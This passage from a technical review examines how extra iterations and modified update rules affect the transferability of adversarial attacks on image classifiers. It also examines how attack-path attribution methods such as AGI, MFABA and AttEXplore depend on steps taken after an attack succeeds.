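A more promising rule uses a held-out surrogate, a model the attacker has but does not use to compute gradients. An attacker with four networks could attack three and test the image on the fourth after each iteration. If the loss on the fourth had not improved for, say, 20 iterations, the attack would stop and return the image that had done best on that network. The test adds little computation because it needs no backward pass. The main drawback is that the attack can't use the fourth network's gradients,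 which might have improved transfer more than a better stopping point would.

None of these studies tested that rule, but Xu and colleagues tested a similar idea. They used a held-out model to choose how gradients should flow through a ResNet-50 surrogate, scoring each candidate by its one-step success on the held-out model. They then measured the chosen version's average success on the black-box models.

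| Model used to choose | Average black-box success |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 29.4% |
| ResNet-50, the surrogate itself | 80.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 83.7% |
| VGG-19 | 83.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 86.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 88.2% |

Choosing with any of the held-out models gave better results than choosing with the surrogate, by 3 to 8 percentage points. The surrogate still worked fairly well, perhaps because a one-step attack has little chance to overfit it. Over hundreds of steps, the surrogate might work less well, which would increase the advantage of using a held-out model.

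A held-out model would not always solve the problem. The success of Suya and colleagues' untargeted attack peaked early against an adversarially trained network, but an ordinary held-out network might have shown no peak.

Computation time can also limit the number of iterations. The organisers of the 2018 competition allowed so little computation that a momentum attack on several surrogates could run for at most 10 iterations, compared with 20 under the previous year's rules. Under such a limit, the speed of each iteration matters as much as its quality. When Suya and colleagues compared attacks at the same number of iterations, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM, a version of SMIMI-FGSM without momentum over time. But MIDI-FGSM was nearly twice as fast and did better when both attacks had the same amount of time.

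This test compared attacks under an equal time limit, but it did not establish when any one of them should stop. An attacker with time to spare can either run more steps or make each step more thorough. Nie and colleagues varied how many random crops of the image their attack used per step, keeping the number of steps at 300. With three crops, an image took about 86 seconds on one graphics card, and average success on six commercial models was 71.7%. With ten crops, it took about 245 seconds and success was 81.4%. The three-crop attack could have run for about 850 steps in that time, but they did not test whether that would have worked as well.

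## Update rules meant to make later steps transfer

Changing how an attack computes its steps can improve transfer more than adding steps does. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* reports untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 that ran for up to 400 iterations, with a budget of 16 levels and steps of two levels. Plain I-FGSM fooled Inception-v3 25.9% of the time after 10 iterations and 34.6% after 400. With momentum, the rate was 53.2% after 10 iterations.

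Most attacks of this kind use their new rule at every iteration, so their results combine its effects before and after success. A few finish an ordinary run and then start a second stage with a different objective. These second stages are the closest to a direct test of what iterations after success can do.

### Momentum

MI-FGSM follows the sign of a running sum of gradients, g:

g₀ = 0, gₙ₊₁ = μ · gₙ + ∇J(xₙ, y) / ‖∇J(xₙ, y)‖₁

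xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · sign(gₙ₊₁) )

The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The decay factor μ sets how quickly old gradients lose weight. The 400-iteration runs use μ = 1, so old gradients keep their full weight.

In an example with two pixel values, a step size of 1.6 levels and μ = 1, the first gradient is (0.060, 0.020). Dividing it by the sum of its absolute values, 0.080, gives g₁ = (0.75, 0.25), so both pixel values rise by 1.6 levels. The second gradient is (0.009, −0.001), and dividing it by 0.010 gives (0.9, −0.1). Adding this to g₁ gives g₂ = (1.65, 0.15), so both values rise again, to 3.2 levels above the original. I-FGSM would have followed only the second gradient and returned the second pixel value to its original level. Momentum therefore makes the perturbation both larger and steadier in this example.

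Suppose the surrogate's label changed after the first step. The second step is then a post-success iteration, but the second pixel value rises only because of a gradient from before the label changed. In a ten-step run where the label changes at step 2, two of the ten gradients in the final sum come from images the surrogate still classified correctly. Turning momentum on only after the label changed would produce a different path.

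### Resized images, scaled copies and look-ahead

The diverse input method (DIM) is the random resizing and padding that DI-FGSM uses. It replaces ∇J(xₙ, y) with

∇J(D(xₙ), y)

where D is the random transformation. Backpropagation runs through the resizing, so the gradient still applies to the original pixel values. A perturbation that works only when its pixels line up exactly with the surrogate's filters should gain little from such gradients.

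Drawing more random copies at each step improves transfer only slightly. In a targeted attack from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* reports 74.9% success with one copy per step and 76.9% with ten. The attack used momentum over 400 iterations, which combines the gradients of hundreds of random copies even with one copy per step.

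SI-NIM combines scaled copies of the image with a look-ahead that comes from Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a standard optimisation method. The attack first moves a temporary copy of the image along the accumulated momentum and then computes gradients there:

x̃ₙ = xₙ + α · μ · gₙ

gₙ₊₁ = μ · gₙ + (1/m) Σᵢ ∇J(Sᵢ(x̃ₙ), y) / ‖∇J(Sᵢ(x̃ₙ), y)‖₁

Each of the m operations Sᵢ multiplies the pixel values by a different factor, for example 1, ½ or ¼. The attack then applies the same sign step as MI-FGSM to the real image. After the first step of the two-pixel example, the look-ahead point would be 1.2 levels further along for the first pixel value and 0.4 for the second.

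On a real image, the look-ahead in this formula almost disappears. The absolute values of g₁'s entries still add up to 1, but a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 entries, so the look-ahead moves each pixel value by only about 0.00001 levels on average. If the program instead divides each gradient by the mean absolute value of its entries, the average look-ahead after one step is 1.6 levels. This choice doesn't affect MI-FGSM, which uses only signs.

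Wang and colleagues tested these refinements separately in their 2026 benchmark. MI-FGSM fooled the benchmark's models 38.3% of the time on average. Adding the look-ahead raised this to 40.0%, adding scaled copies to 47.9%, and adding random resizing to 49.6%.

Zhu and colleagues call SI-NIM "noise injection", although its formula contains no noise. They present it, like momentum and rescaling, as a strategy for the steps after success, but its formula also applies from the first iteration. The higher success rates of all these attacks therefore reflect whole runs, not just the steps after success, and the refinements may also change when an attack first crosses the decision boundary.

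### A finished example as a guide

In 2019, Huang, Katsman and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, proposed a second stage that works on one of the surrogate's hidden layers. The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) has three steps:

1. Run an ordinary attack, such as ten iterations of MI-FGSM, to obtain an adversarial example x′.
2. Choose a hidden layer, whose output is F, and record the change that x′ causes there: Δ′ = F(x′) − F(x).
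3. Return to the original image and run another ten iterations that maximise the dot product Δ″ · Δ′, where Δ″ is the change that the new image causes in the same layer.

The dot product rewards the size of a change as well as how closely it follows the guide's direction. Suppose the layer has two outputs and Δ′ is (3, 4). A change of (6, 8) has the same direction and twice the size, and it scores 50. A change of (12, 4) points in a somewhat different direction but scores 52. The attack can thus follow the guide's direction less closely in exchange for a larger change. It does this in a hidden layer because the perturbation budget limits how much the pixels change, but not how much the layer's output changes.

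Huang and colleagues compared ILA with 20 iterations of MI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives the share of images each network still classified correctly after an attack built on ResNet-18, so lower figures are better for the attacker.

| Network | MI-FGSM, 20 iterations | MI-FGSM, 10 iterations, then ILA, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (surrogate) | 5.7% | 11.3% |
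| SENet-18 | 33.8% | 30.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 35.1% | 30.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 45.1% | 37.7% |

ILA fooled the surrogate less often and the other three networks more often. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an attack should make as much progress on the surrogate as possible. The improvement was much larger when the Carlini–Wagner attack was the first stage, with DenseNet-121's accuracy falling from 84.4% to 41.7%. But that attack keeps its perturbations small and ILA does not, so larger perturbations could account for much of the difference.

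The choice of hidden layer has a large effect on the result, and the attacker has to make it without access to the black-box model. At each layer of the surrogate, Huang and colleagues divided the new image's change by the guide's, and they chose the last layer where this ratio peaked. With MI-FGSM as the first stage, this rule picked the best layer for three of the four surrogates and came close for the fourth.

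ILA starts again from the original image rather than continuing the first attack. Its results therefore show that a finished example contains useful information about direction, but not that changing the example further would help. The gains also vary between target models. In the 2026 benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ILA fooled VGG-16 more often than MI-FGSM did (68.7% against 57.9%) but Inception-v3 less often (33.4% against 37.4%).

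### Fine-tuning a finished targeted example

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduces Averaging along Fine-tuning (AaF). The method starts from a finished adversarial example, produced by 160 iterations of a targeted attack, and changes it further with a new objective.

The method first measures how strongly each feature in a hidden layer raises the target class's logit. It averages this measurement over copies of the image with random patches masked, so that it depends less on details peculiar to the surrogate. It then makes the same measurement for the original class on the original image and subtracts 0.2 times the result. Each feature f_k now has a weight w_k, positive if it mainly supports the target class and negative if it mainly supports the original one. The fine-tuning iterations raise the weighted sum

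Σₖ wₖ · fₖ(x′)

while keeping the image within the budget. An older method, feature-space fine-tuning (FFT), does much the same and returns the last image.

Zeng and colleagues observed that the images produced by FFT tended to oscillate around the edge of a flat region of the loss, so their method returns a weighted average of the images from successive steps. Each image has 0.8 times the weight of the next one. If a pixel's value is 130, 132 and 130 in the last three images, the weights are 0.64, 0.8 and 1, and the average over these three is 130.7.

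The table gives targeted success rates after 200 ordinary iterations without fine-tuning, and after 160 ordinary iterations followed by ten iterations of one of three kinds of fine-tuning. AaF also has a short warm-up before it starts averaging.

| Surrogate → black-box model | Loss in the first stage | No fine-tuning | ILA | FFT | AaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 44.9% | 61.9% | 60.4% | 66.3% |
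| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | Logit | 70.0% | 73.5% | 75.3% | 78.6% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | Logit | 9.1% | 15.7% | 15.8% | 18.7% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 11.3% | 27.6% | 34.8% | 50.3% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | Logit | 37.1% | 49.7% | 49.3% | 53.2% |

Fine-tuning helped most where the first attack was weakest. Zhao and colleagues had found that 200 more cross-entropy iterations raised the transfer success rate from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 by only 0.1 percentage points. In the fine-tuning experiments, a short second stage raised that rate from 11.3% to 50.3%. Targeted attacks with these losses nearly always fool the surrogate long before iteration 160, so almost all of the fine-tuning happens after the attack has succeeded on the surrogate.

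A new objective can also reduce transfer. When the surrogate was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, FFT lowered the logit attack's success on DenseNet-121 from 78.6% to 76.0%, and AaF raised it only to 79.3%.

In the benchmark, FFT did worse on average than the logit attack (13.3% against 14.8%), although it fooled the surrogate far more often. These two results contradict Wang and colleagues' conclusion that attacks on hidden features consistently beat attacks on logits in targeted transfer. The starting point may matter, because all the first-stage attacks in Zeng and colleagues' experiments already used momentum, smoothed gradients and random resizing.

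### Flat regions and a late start

Another way to change the objective is to look for an image whose neighbours also have a high loss. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) does this by protecting the attack against its worst nearby point. For an untargeted attack, it solves

max over x′ of [ min over n of J(x′ + n, y) ], with |nᵢ| ≤ εₙ for every pixel value i

The image x′ must also stay within the usual budget. At each iteration, the attack finds the reverse perturbation n by taking several small steps from x′ that lower the loss. It then updates x′ using the gradient at x′ + n.

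Suppose one image has a loss of 12 that falls to 3 within the search range, while another has a loss of 9 that never falls below 8. An ordinary attack would select the first image, while RAP would select the second. If another model's loss surface is slightly different, the first image may no longer be at the narrow peak, but the second probably still has a high loss.

This argument works best for small changes to one model, and the differences between ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 are large. The researchers confirmed that RAP's images lie in flatter regions by moving them in random directions and recording the change in loss. They did this on the surrogate, so the evidence that flatness helps on other models comes from the transfer rates.

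They also tried a late start, running the attack normally for 100 iterations before beginning RAP. The table gives untargeted success from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 when RAP is combined with MI-FGSM.

| Iterations | MI-FGSM alone | RAP from the start | RAP after 100 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.2% | 26.2% | 53.2% |
| 100 | 50.7% | 58.7% | 50.7% |
| 200 | 51.0% | 68.9% | 64.3% |
| 300 | 50.6% | 73.4% | 73.6% |
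| 400 | 50.3% | 75.9% | 77.4% |

The late start is the clearest evidence that iterations after success can improve transfer if they use a suitable update rule. The attacks in the second and fourth columns are the same up to iteration 100. By then, MI-FGSM should have fooled ResNet-50 on nearly every image, since it did so 99.9% of the time within ten steps in the benchmark. Each pixel value could also have reached its limit by step 8. From iteration 100 to 400, ordinary momentum steps lowered transfer success by 0.4 percentage points, while RAP steps raised it by 26.7.

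With eight inner steps per iteration, RAP's last 300 iterations take 2,700 gradient computations instead of 300. But MI-FGSM had stopped improving by iteration 10, so using the extra computation to run it for more steps would probably not have made it match RAP.

Starting RAP immediately brought no lasting advantage and halved success after ten iterations. The researchers suggest that seeking transferable images is wasteful while the attack is still weak on the surrogate. In their targeted experiments, longer delays before starting RAP helped more, up to about 100 iterations, after which results changed little. This supports part of what Zhu and colleagues describe, because some refinements work better when they start after the early steps. However, none of these runs used RAP only at the beginning, so they don't show how much of its benefit the early steps could provide alone.

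RAP also helped targeted attacks. Attacks built on ResNet-50 with momentum, smoothed gradients and random resizing succeeded against DenseNet-121 about 67% of the time at iteration 100. Continuing unchanged raised this to 74.9% by iteration 400, while switching to RAP raised it to 88.5%. In a 2022 test of 500 images on Google's image-recognition service, starting RAP late increased the number of images with the target class among the ten returned labels from 232 to 342.

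A late start did not always help. When I-FGSM used VGG-16 as the surrogate, starting late barely changed the success rate on ResNet-50 (54.2%, compared with 53.7%). It also made little difference against an adversarially trained network with blocks that denoise its hidden features.

### Sampling around the image

A flat region of the loss surface isn't much use to an attack if the loss there is low. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) argues that momentum attacks find high but narrow peaks, while attacks that average gradients over random nearby points find flatter but lower ones. Gradients vary between random points, so their average may not lead towards the highest part of a flat region.

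Their method, gradient-guided sampling (GGS), chooses each nearby point with the help of the previous point's gradient:

x̂ᵢ = xₙ + |p| · sign(∇J(x̂ᵢ₋₁, y))

The entries of p are random numbers between −ζ and ζ, where ζ is the sampling radius. The size of each entry sets how far the next sample moves, and the previous gradient sets the direction. For example, if p is −3 for some pixel value and the previous gradient was positive there, the next sample raises that value by 3 levels. The attack adds up the gradients at all the samples, uses the sum in the momentum formula and takes one ordinary sign step.

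GGS and RAP both aim for flat regions, but they compute gradients at opposite kinds of points. RAP first moves to a nearby point where the loss is lower, whereas GGS samples in directions where it should be higher. Niu and colleagues support their account with plots showing that GGS's images lie in flat regions and have a higher loss than images from an earlier flatness-seeking attack. Since both searches can lead to flat regions, flatness alone doesn't determine which points an attack should sample. GGS samples around the image from the first iteration onward, so it provides no separate evidence about steps taken after the attack succeeds.

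### What transfers best under common settings

Wang and colleagues grouped more than a hundred attacks by what they change. The next table gives two simple baselines and the best untargeted attack in each group. The attacks ran for ten steps by default. The averages cover eight ordinary networks and five defences. They include ResNet-50, the surrogate for most attacks. The last column gives the success rate on ViT, a vision transformer that none of these attacks used as a surrogate.

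| What the attack changes | Attack | Average success | Success on ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain iteration) | I-FGSM | 27.7% | 7.5% |
| Adds momentum | MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 14.5% |
| Gradient calculation | MEF | 77.5% | 68.4% |
| Input image | OPS | 91.2% | 90.6% |
| Loss function | BFA | 71.6% | 52.7% |
| Surrogate model | DRA | 86.4% | 75.3% |
| Uses a trained generator | LTP | 75.1% | 53.5% |
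| Number of surrogates | MBA | 74.1% | 53.7% |

OPS, which combines image transformations with random perturbations, leads by a wide margin on ViT. DRA comes second. It fine-tunes the surrogate before the attack so that the model's gradients better reflect the distribution of natural images. The two best attacks that change only the gradient calculation, MEF and PGN, both search for flat regions. The benchmark did not include GGS.

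In targeted attacks, L2T had the highest average success rate, at 56.6%. It learns which image transformations to combine at each iteration. Although L2T was designed for untargeted attacks, it beat the best image-transforming method designed for targeted ones, the Everywhere attack, which averaged 41.3%. Defences still stopped most targeted attacks. Against an adversarially trained network, OPS succeeded 45.2% of the time and no other attack exceeded 0.3%.

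These comparisons aren't entirely fair, even with common settings. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing attacks from different groups, partly because an attacker can combine them, and point out that many recent attacks compute several gradients per step. The attacks in the group with several surrogates could also use gradients from four of the networks included in their average.

The benchmark may not even use the same number of steps for every attack. In its original paper, RAP was well behind MI-FGSM on Inception-v3 after ten iterations, but in the benchmark it was far ahead, at 63.0% against 37.4%. The benchmark's code sets some options separately for each attack, so RAP may have run for longer there.

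## Attribution maps built from the path of an attack

In each iteration of a gradient attack, multiplying a pixel value's gradient by its change estimates how much that change raised the loss. Several attribution methods add up these products over the whole attack and use the totals to explain why the model gave the original image its label. These methods explain only the attacked model, so the altered image doesn't have to fool any other. But if the attack continues after it succeeds, the products from the later iterations are also added to the totals and can change which pixels seem to matter most.

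### Integrated gradients

These methods build on integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to correct a fault in the simplest kind of attribution, which uses only the gradient at the image. Suppose a model's output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x is given zero attribution, even though changing x from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

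Integrated gradients compares the input x with a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of information. For images, the baseline is usually a black picture. The method collects gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input and gives feature i the score

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂xᵢ da

Here F is the model's output, such as the probability of cat, and a rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the input differs from the baseline by 2, so x gets a score of ½ × 2 = 1. In practice, a program approximates the integral from 20 to 300 gradients along the line.

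The scores always add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

If the probability of cat is 0.98 for the picture and 0.01 for the black image, the scores add up to 0.97. This holds for any path between the two images, but the path affects how the total is divided among the features. For example, with the function min(x₁, x₂), the baseline could be (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). On the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller value, so it gets all the credit. If x₁ moves to its final value first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ begins to rise, so x₂ gets all the credit.

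The scores also depend on the baseline. When the baseline is black, a black pixel in the photograph has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so its score is zero however much the model relies on it. *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* (Pan, Li and Zhu, 2021) illustrates this with a photograph of an elephant in shadow, where integrated gradients fails to highlight the animal's body. A baseline of white noise or a blurred copy of the photograph would avoid this problem, but Pan and colleagues point out that there is no clear reason to prefer one of these baselines over another.

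### An adversarial example as the baseline

Their method, Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), uses an adversarial example instead. They argue that a model which labels a picture "cat" also rejects every other label. If an attack turns the label into "dog", the difference between the two images shows which changes make the model stop preferring cat to dog. Because the class probabilities always add up to 1, their gradients add up to zero:

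∇p_cat = −∇p_dog − ∇p_fox

An explanation of why the model chose cat can therefore combine explanations of why it rejected dog and fox. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, AGI highlights only the animal's body when it compares koala with toilet tissue. When it compares koala with polecat, it also highlights part of the tree trunk, perhaps because koalas live in trees and polecats don't.

An adversarial baseline avoids the need to decide which image contains no information, but some arbitrary choices remain. Mądry and colleagues found that attacks on the same image can end far apart, so the attribution map depends on the attack's starting point, step size and target class.

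The choice of baseline also affects what the scores measure. A black image contains no cat, but an adversarial example still looks like one because the attack can change each pixel value only slightly. Scores computed with an adversarial baseline therefore mostly reflect how strongly the model responds to small changes. Finding out which visible parts of the cat the model uses may require a different comparison.

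AGI also replaces the straight line with the path of the attack. Pan and colleagues reason that because a network's last layer is usually linear, the shortest path in the features that enter it corresponds to a curve in pixel values, and that following the gradient finds this curve. The argument is loose, since a gradient step on the pixels may not move those features in a straight line. AGI's steps also use only the sign of the gradient, so they follow it only roughly.

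For a sequence of images x₀ to x_T, an attack-path attribution gives pixel value i the score

Aᵢ = Σₜ (xₜ₊₁,ᵢ − xₜ,ᵢ) · ∂L(xₜ)/∂xᵢ, summed from t = 0 to T − 1

where L(x) is the cross-entropy loss J(x, y) for the original label. A positive score means that the changes to that pixel value raised the loss.

A pixel value can get a nonzero score even if it ends at its original level. Suppose an attack raises it by 1.6 levels when its gradient is +0.020 and later lowers it by 1.6 levels when its gradient is −0.010. Its score is 0.032 + 0.016 = 0.048. Integrated gradients between the same two images would give it a score of zero.

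### What the later steps add

For a small step, the products for all the pixel values add up to approximately the rise in the loss, L(xₜ₊₁) − L(xₜ). Over the whole run, every intermediate loss therefore cancels, and the remaining total splits at the crossing step s:

Σᵢ Aᵢ ≈ L(x_T) − L(x₀) = [L(x_s) − L(x₀)] + [L(x_T) − L(x_s)]

Each pixel value's score splits the same way. Steps 1 to s contribute to the first bracket, and the iterations after success contribute to the second.

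A two-class model shows how unequal the two parts can be. Its loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. Suppose an attack moves the margin from 4 to 0, where the label changes, and then to −6. Feature A, perhaps the cat's face, causes three quarters of each step's margin change before the crossing and one quarter after it. Feature B, perhaps the grass behind the cat, causes the rest. The table treats the steps as so small that x_s lies exactly on the boundary.

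| Part of the attack | Margin | Loss | Rise in loss | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before success | 4 → 0 | 0.018 → 0.693 | 0.675 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| After success | 0 → −6 | 0.693 → 6.002 | 5.309 | 1.33 | 3.98 |
| Whole run | 4 → −6 | 0.018 → 6.002 | 5.984 | 1.83 | 4.15 |

About 89% of the total comes from steps taken after the attack succeeds. For the same image and model, a map built only from the earlier steps would highlight the face, while a map built from the whole run would highlight the grass.

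The part before the crossing shows which changes flip the decision, and the part after it shows which changes deepen the error. Someone who wants to know why the model chose cat over dog will usually care more about the face, while someone studying what makes the model confident in its mistake will care more about the grass. Adding the two parts together mixes these effects and gives most of the weight to the changes that deepen the error.

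The weight of the later steps depends on which output the method uses. The next table repeats the example for two outputs, the margin and the probability of the true class, and counts reductions as positive.

| Output | Change before success | Change after success | Share after success | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.675 | 5.309 | 89% | 1.83 | 4.15 |
| Margin | 4 | 6 | 60% | 4.50 | 5.50 |
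| Probability of the true class | 0.482 | 0.498 | 51% | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The loss gives the most weight to the later steps because its gradient with respect to the margin keeps growing until the model is almost certain of the wrong class. If the attack continued to a margin of −10, the share of the total change that occurs after success would rise to 93% for the loss but stay at 51% for the probability, which is already close to zero. AGI uses the probability of the true class, so a few extra steps would distort its scores less than they would if it used the loss.

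The choice of baseline also gives a reason to continue past the boundary. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, because the scores then add up to nearly the whole output. In the example, the probability of the true class is 0.5 at the boundary, so the first part of the path explains only the fall from 0.98 to 0.5. At a margin of −6, the probability is 0.002, so the last image is a better baseline by this criterion.

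Late steps can also add to the scores without raising the loss. Suppose a pixel value jumps back and forth across a peak in the loss, with a gradient of +0.01 on one side and −0.01 on the other. Each jump of 1.6 levels adds 0.016 to its score, though the loss is the same on both sides. An attack that runs long after its loss has levelled off could therefore give high scores to pixel values that only oscillate.

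### Where each method ends its path

Besides AGI, four methods published between 2021 and 2024 use adversarial examples or attack steps in this way. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) introduced boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG). Zhiyu Zhu is the first author of the papers that introduced the other three: MFABA (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), AttEXplore (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and Local Attribution, from *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024).

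| Method | Path | Where it ends | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Targeted attacks towards several wrong classes | When the label becomes the chosen class | Up to a preset cap, such as 20 |
| BIG | Straight line between the input and an adversarial example | At the closest adversarial example found | Not an attack path |
| MFABA | Untargeted attack | When the label changes | Up to 50, usually 3 to 10 |
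| AttEXplore | Untargeted attack using altered copies of the image | After a fixed count | 10 |
| Local Attribution | Separate small moves from the original image | After a fixed count | 20 or 30 for each kind of attack |

AGI stops when the label changes because the adversarial example it finds there replaces the baseline. The 2024 technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* describes the same stopping rule. The cap on steps only keeps a stuck attack from running forever. On ImageNet, Pan and colleagues run the attack towards 20 randomly chosen wrong classes and add up the results.

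AGI's path can still contain steps after the first wrong label. An attack meant to change the label from koala to polecat may first change it to some third animal. An untargeted attack would have succeeded at that point, but the targeted attack has to continue until the label is polecat. Zhu and colleagues argue in the AttEXplore paper that crossing other classes' boundaries on the way biases AGI's path and adds unnecessary steps.

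BIG separates the search for an adversarial example from the calculation of the scores. Wang and colleagues run several attacks within a time limit, then compute ordinary integrated gradients with the closest adversarial example as the baseline. They want the explanation to reflect boundaries near the image, because a line from a distant black image may cross boundaries that have little to do with the decision. Finding the exact nearest boundary is computationally intractable in general, so the example may lie somewhat beyond it.

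Continuing the search after success can therefore make BIG's explanation more local. If a minimum-norm attack finds a smaller change after its first success, BIG uses that change, and the discarded steps contribute nothing to the scores.

MFABA runs an untargeted attack and, like AGI, adds up the steps of the attack itself. Zhu and colleagues stop the attack when the label changes "to avoid potential bias", but don't explain the bias. Judging by the split at the crossing step, it may be that the larger rise in loss after success would outweigh what happened before it. Stopping also saves time, since most attacks need only 3 to 10 of the 50 permitted steps.

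Even so, MFABA's last step overshoots the boundary. If that step moves the margin in the two-class model from 1 to −2, the loss rises from 0.31 to 2.13. The loss at the boundary is 0.69, so 79% of this rise occurs beyond it. Smaller steps would reduce the overshoot, but the attack would take longer.

MFABA also improves the sum by averaging the gradients at the two ends of each step. When the margin falls from 1 to −1, the loss rises by exactly 1. The gradient at the start puts this rise at 0.54, while the average gives 1. Averaging also removes the false credit for jumping across a peak, because +0.01 and −0.01 cancel.

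Zhu and colleagues tested this correction by comparing the total of the scores with the actual rise in loss. Averaging reduced the error from 0.261 to 0.012 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.021 to 0.012 for EfficientNet on ImageNet. Their printed formula divides the total by the rise, which would give 1 for a perfect match, so these figures are presumably the relative gap between the two.

They also found that raw class scores can be misleading. In their example, an attack changes the scores of classes A, B and C from 0.40, 0.50 and 0.55 to 0.50, 0.65 and 0.60. The label changes from C to B even though C's score rises, so an attribution based on that score would count the change as support for C. After softmax, C's probability falls from 0.36 to 0.34, so the change has the right sign.

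AttEXplore drops the stopping rule. At each of its ten iterations, it makes 20 copies of the current image, adds noise to them, randomly changes their frequencies, and averages the gradients. The formulas contain no check of the label, so if the predicted label changes at step 2, the remaining eight steps still contribute to the image's attribution scores.

The AttEXplore paper justifies using a transferable attack, but not this particular number of steps. According to Zhu and colleagues, training images usually lie far from the decision boundary, so the boundary's exact position is unreliable and an ordinary attack may end at a point that overfits that boundary. They argue that a transferable attack crosses more general boundaries and therefore identifies important features more reliably. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* keeps this framework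 in its method, AttEXplore++, and also claims that the steps after success are meant to improve transfer.

However, a technique that helps transfer does not necessarily help explanation. *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach, using integrated gradients to guide attacks. The researchers point out that attribution depends on the size of the gradient times the input change, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, whereas an attack depends mainly on the gradient's sign. Explanations can use several kinds of baseline, but when the researchers replaced an attack's black baseline with six arbitrary ones, average success on other models and defences fell from 50.8% to 13.6%. Wherever such a baseline is brighter than the image, the input change is negative and reverses the gradient's sign.

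AttEXplore's proof of completeness uses the gradient at the current image, but its algorithm uses the average gradient over altered copies of that image. The scores therefore need not add up to the rise in loss on the images along the path, and the split at the crossing step is only approximate.

### Keeping the path close to the image

In Local Attribution, Zhu and colleagues argue that once an image has moved so far that the model no longer makes its original decision, the image's gradients provide little information about what supported that decision. They compare using these gradients to removing the cat from a picture and then asking which of the remaining pixels matter most for the label "cat". In their illustration of an attack, the image loses its original label after about two iterations, and they conclude that later images cannot meaningfully guide the attribution.

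Their solution limits how far each pixel can move instead of checking the label. A pixel value may change by at most 1/s of its size, with s = 20 by default, so a value of 200 may change by 10 levels and a value of 40 by 2. The method uses half of this allowance to choose a nearby image and the other half to measure the effect of a further step. It repeats this 20 times for most networks and 30 times for one vision transformer, starting from the original image each time.

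Because the moves don't join up into a path, their losses do not cancel as they do in the other methods. No final image x_T determines the total, and running more steps adds samples near the original image without taking the attack further, so the loss after success does not grow with the number of steps. Some sampled images may still change label, because a small change can be enough to alter an ordinary network's prediction and the algorithm never checks for this.

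The paper goes further and defines an image as outside the model's normal range whenever the model's decision differs from the original one. This definition is too broad. If the original image is classified as a cat, a natural photograph of a dog would count as outside the range, even though the model should handle such images. A badly distorted image that keeps the label "cat" would count as inside it. A changed label shows that the gradient now relates to a different decision, but the gradient may still be meaningful.

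### Longer paths in practice

The AttEXplore paper tests how the number of iterations affects the maps, using insertion and deletion scores. The insertion score measures how quickly the model's confidence in the original label rises as pixels are restored, starting with the most important. The deletion score measures how quickly that confidence falls as pixels are removed in the same order. Better maps have higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores.

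| Iterations | Inception-v3 insertion | Inception-v3 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | ResNet-50 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.424 | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.449 | 0.029 | 0.384 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.461 | 0.030 | 0.397 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.464 | 0.031 | 0.402 | 0.031 |
| 30 | 0.466 | 0.034 | 0.403 | 0.034 |

The insertion score rises quickly over the first four iterations and hardly changes after ten. The deletion score gets slightly worse throughout. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the number of iterations has little effect. That is fair for the range they discuss in the main text, from 5 to 30 iterations.

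If most images lose their label after about two iterations here too, many of the later steps come after the attack has succeeded. In that case, these steps do not ruin the explanation, contrary to what the argument for Local Attribution suggests, but they add little benefit after the first few. The two-feature example shows only that the ranking of features can reverse. On real photographs, the same regions may matter both before and after the label changes.

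The longer runs may have used smaller steps, as in many comparisons of attack length, and so may not have gone further past the boundary. The averages also combine images that cross the boundary at different steps with some that may never cross it.

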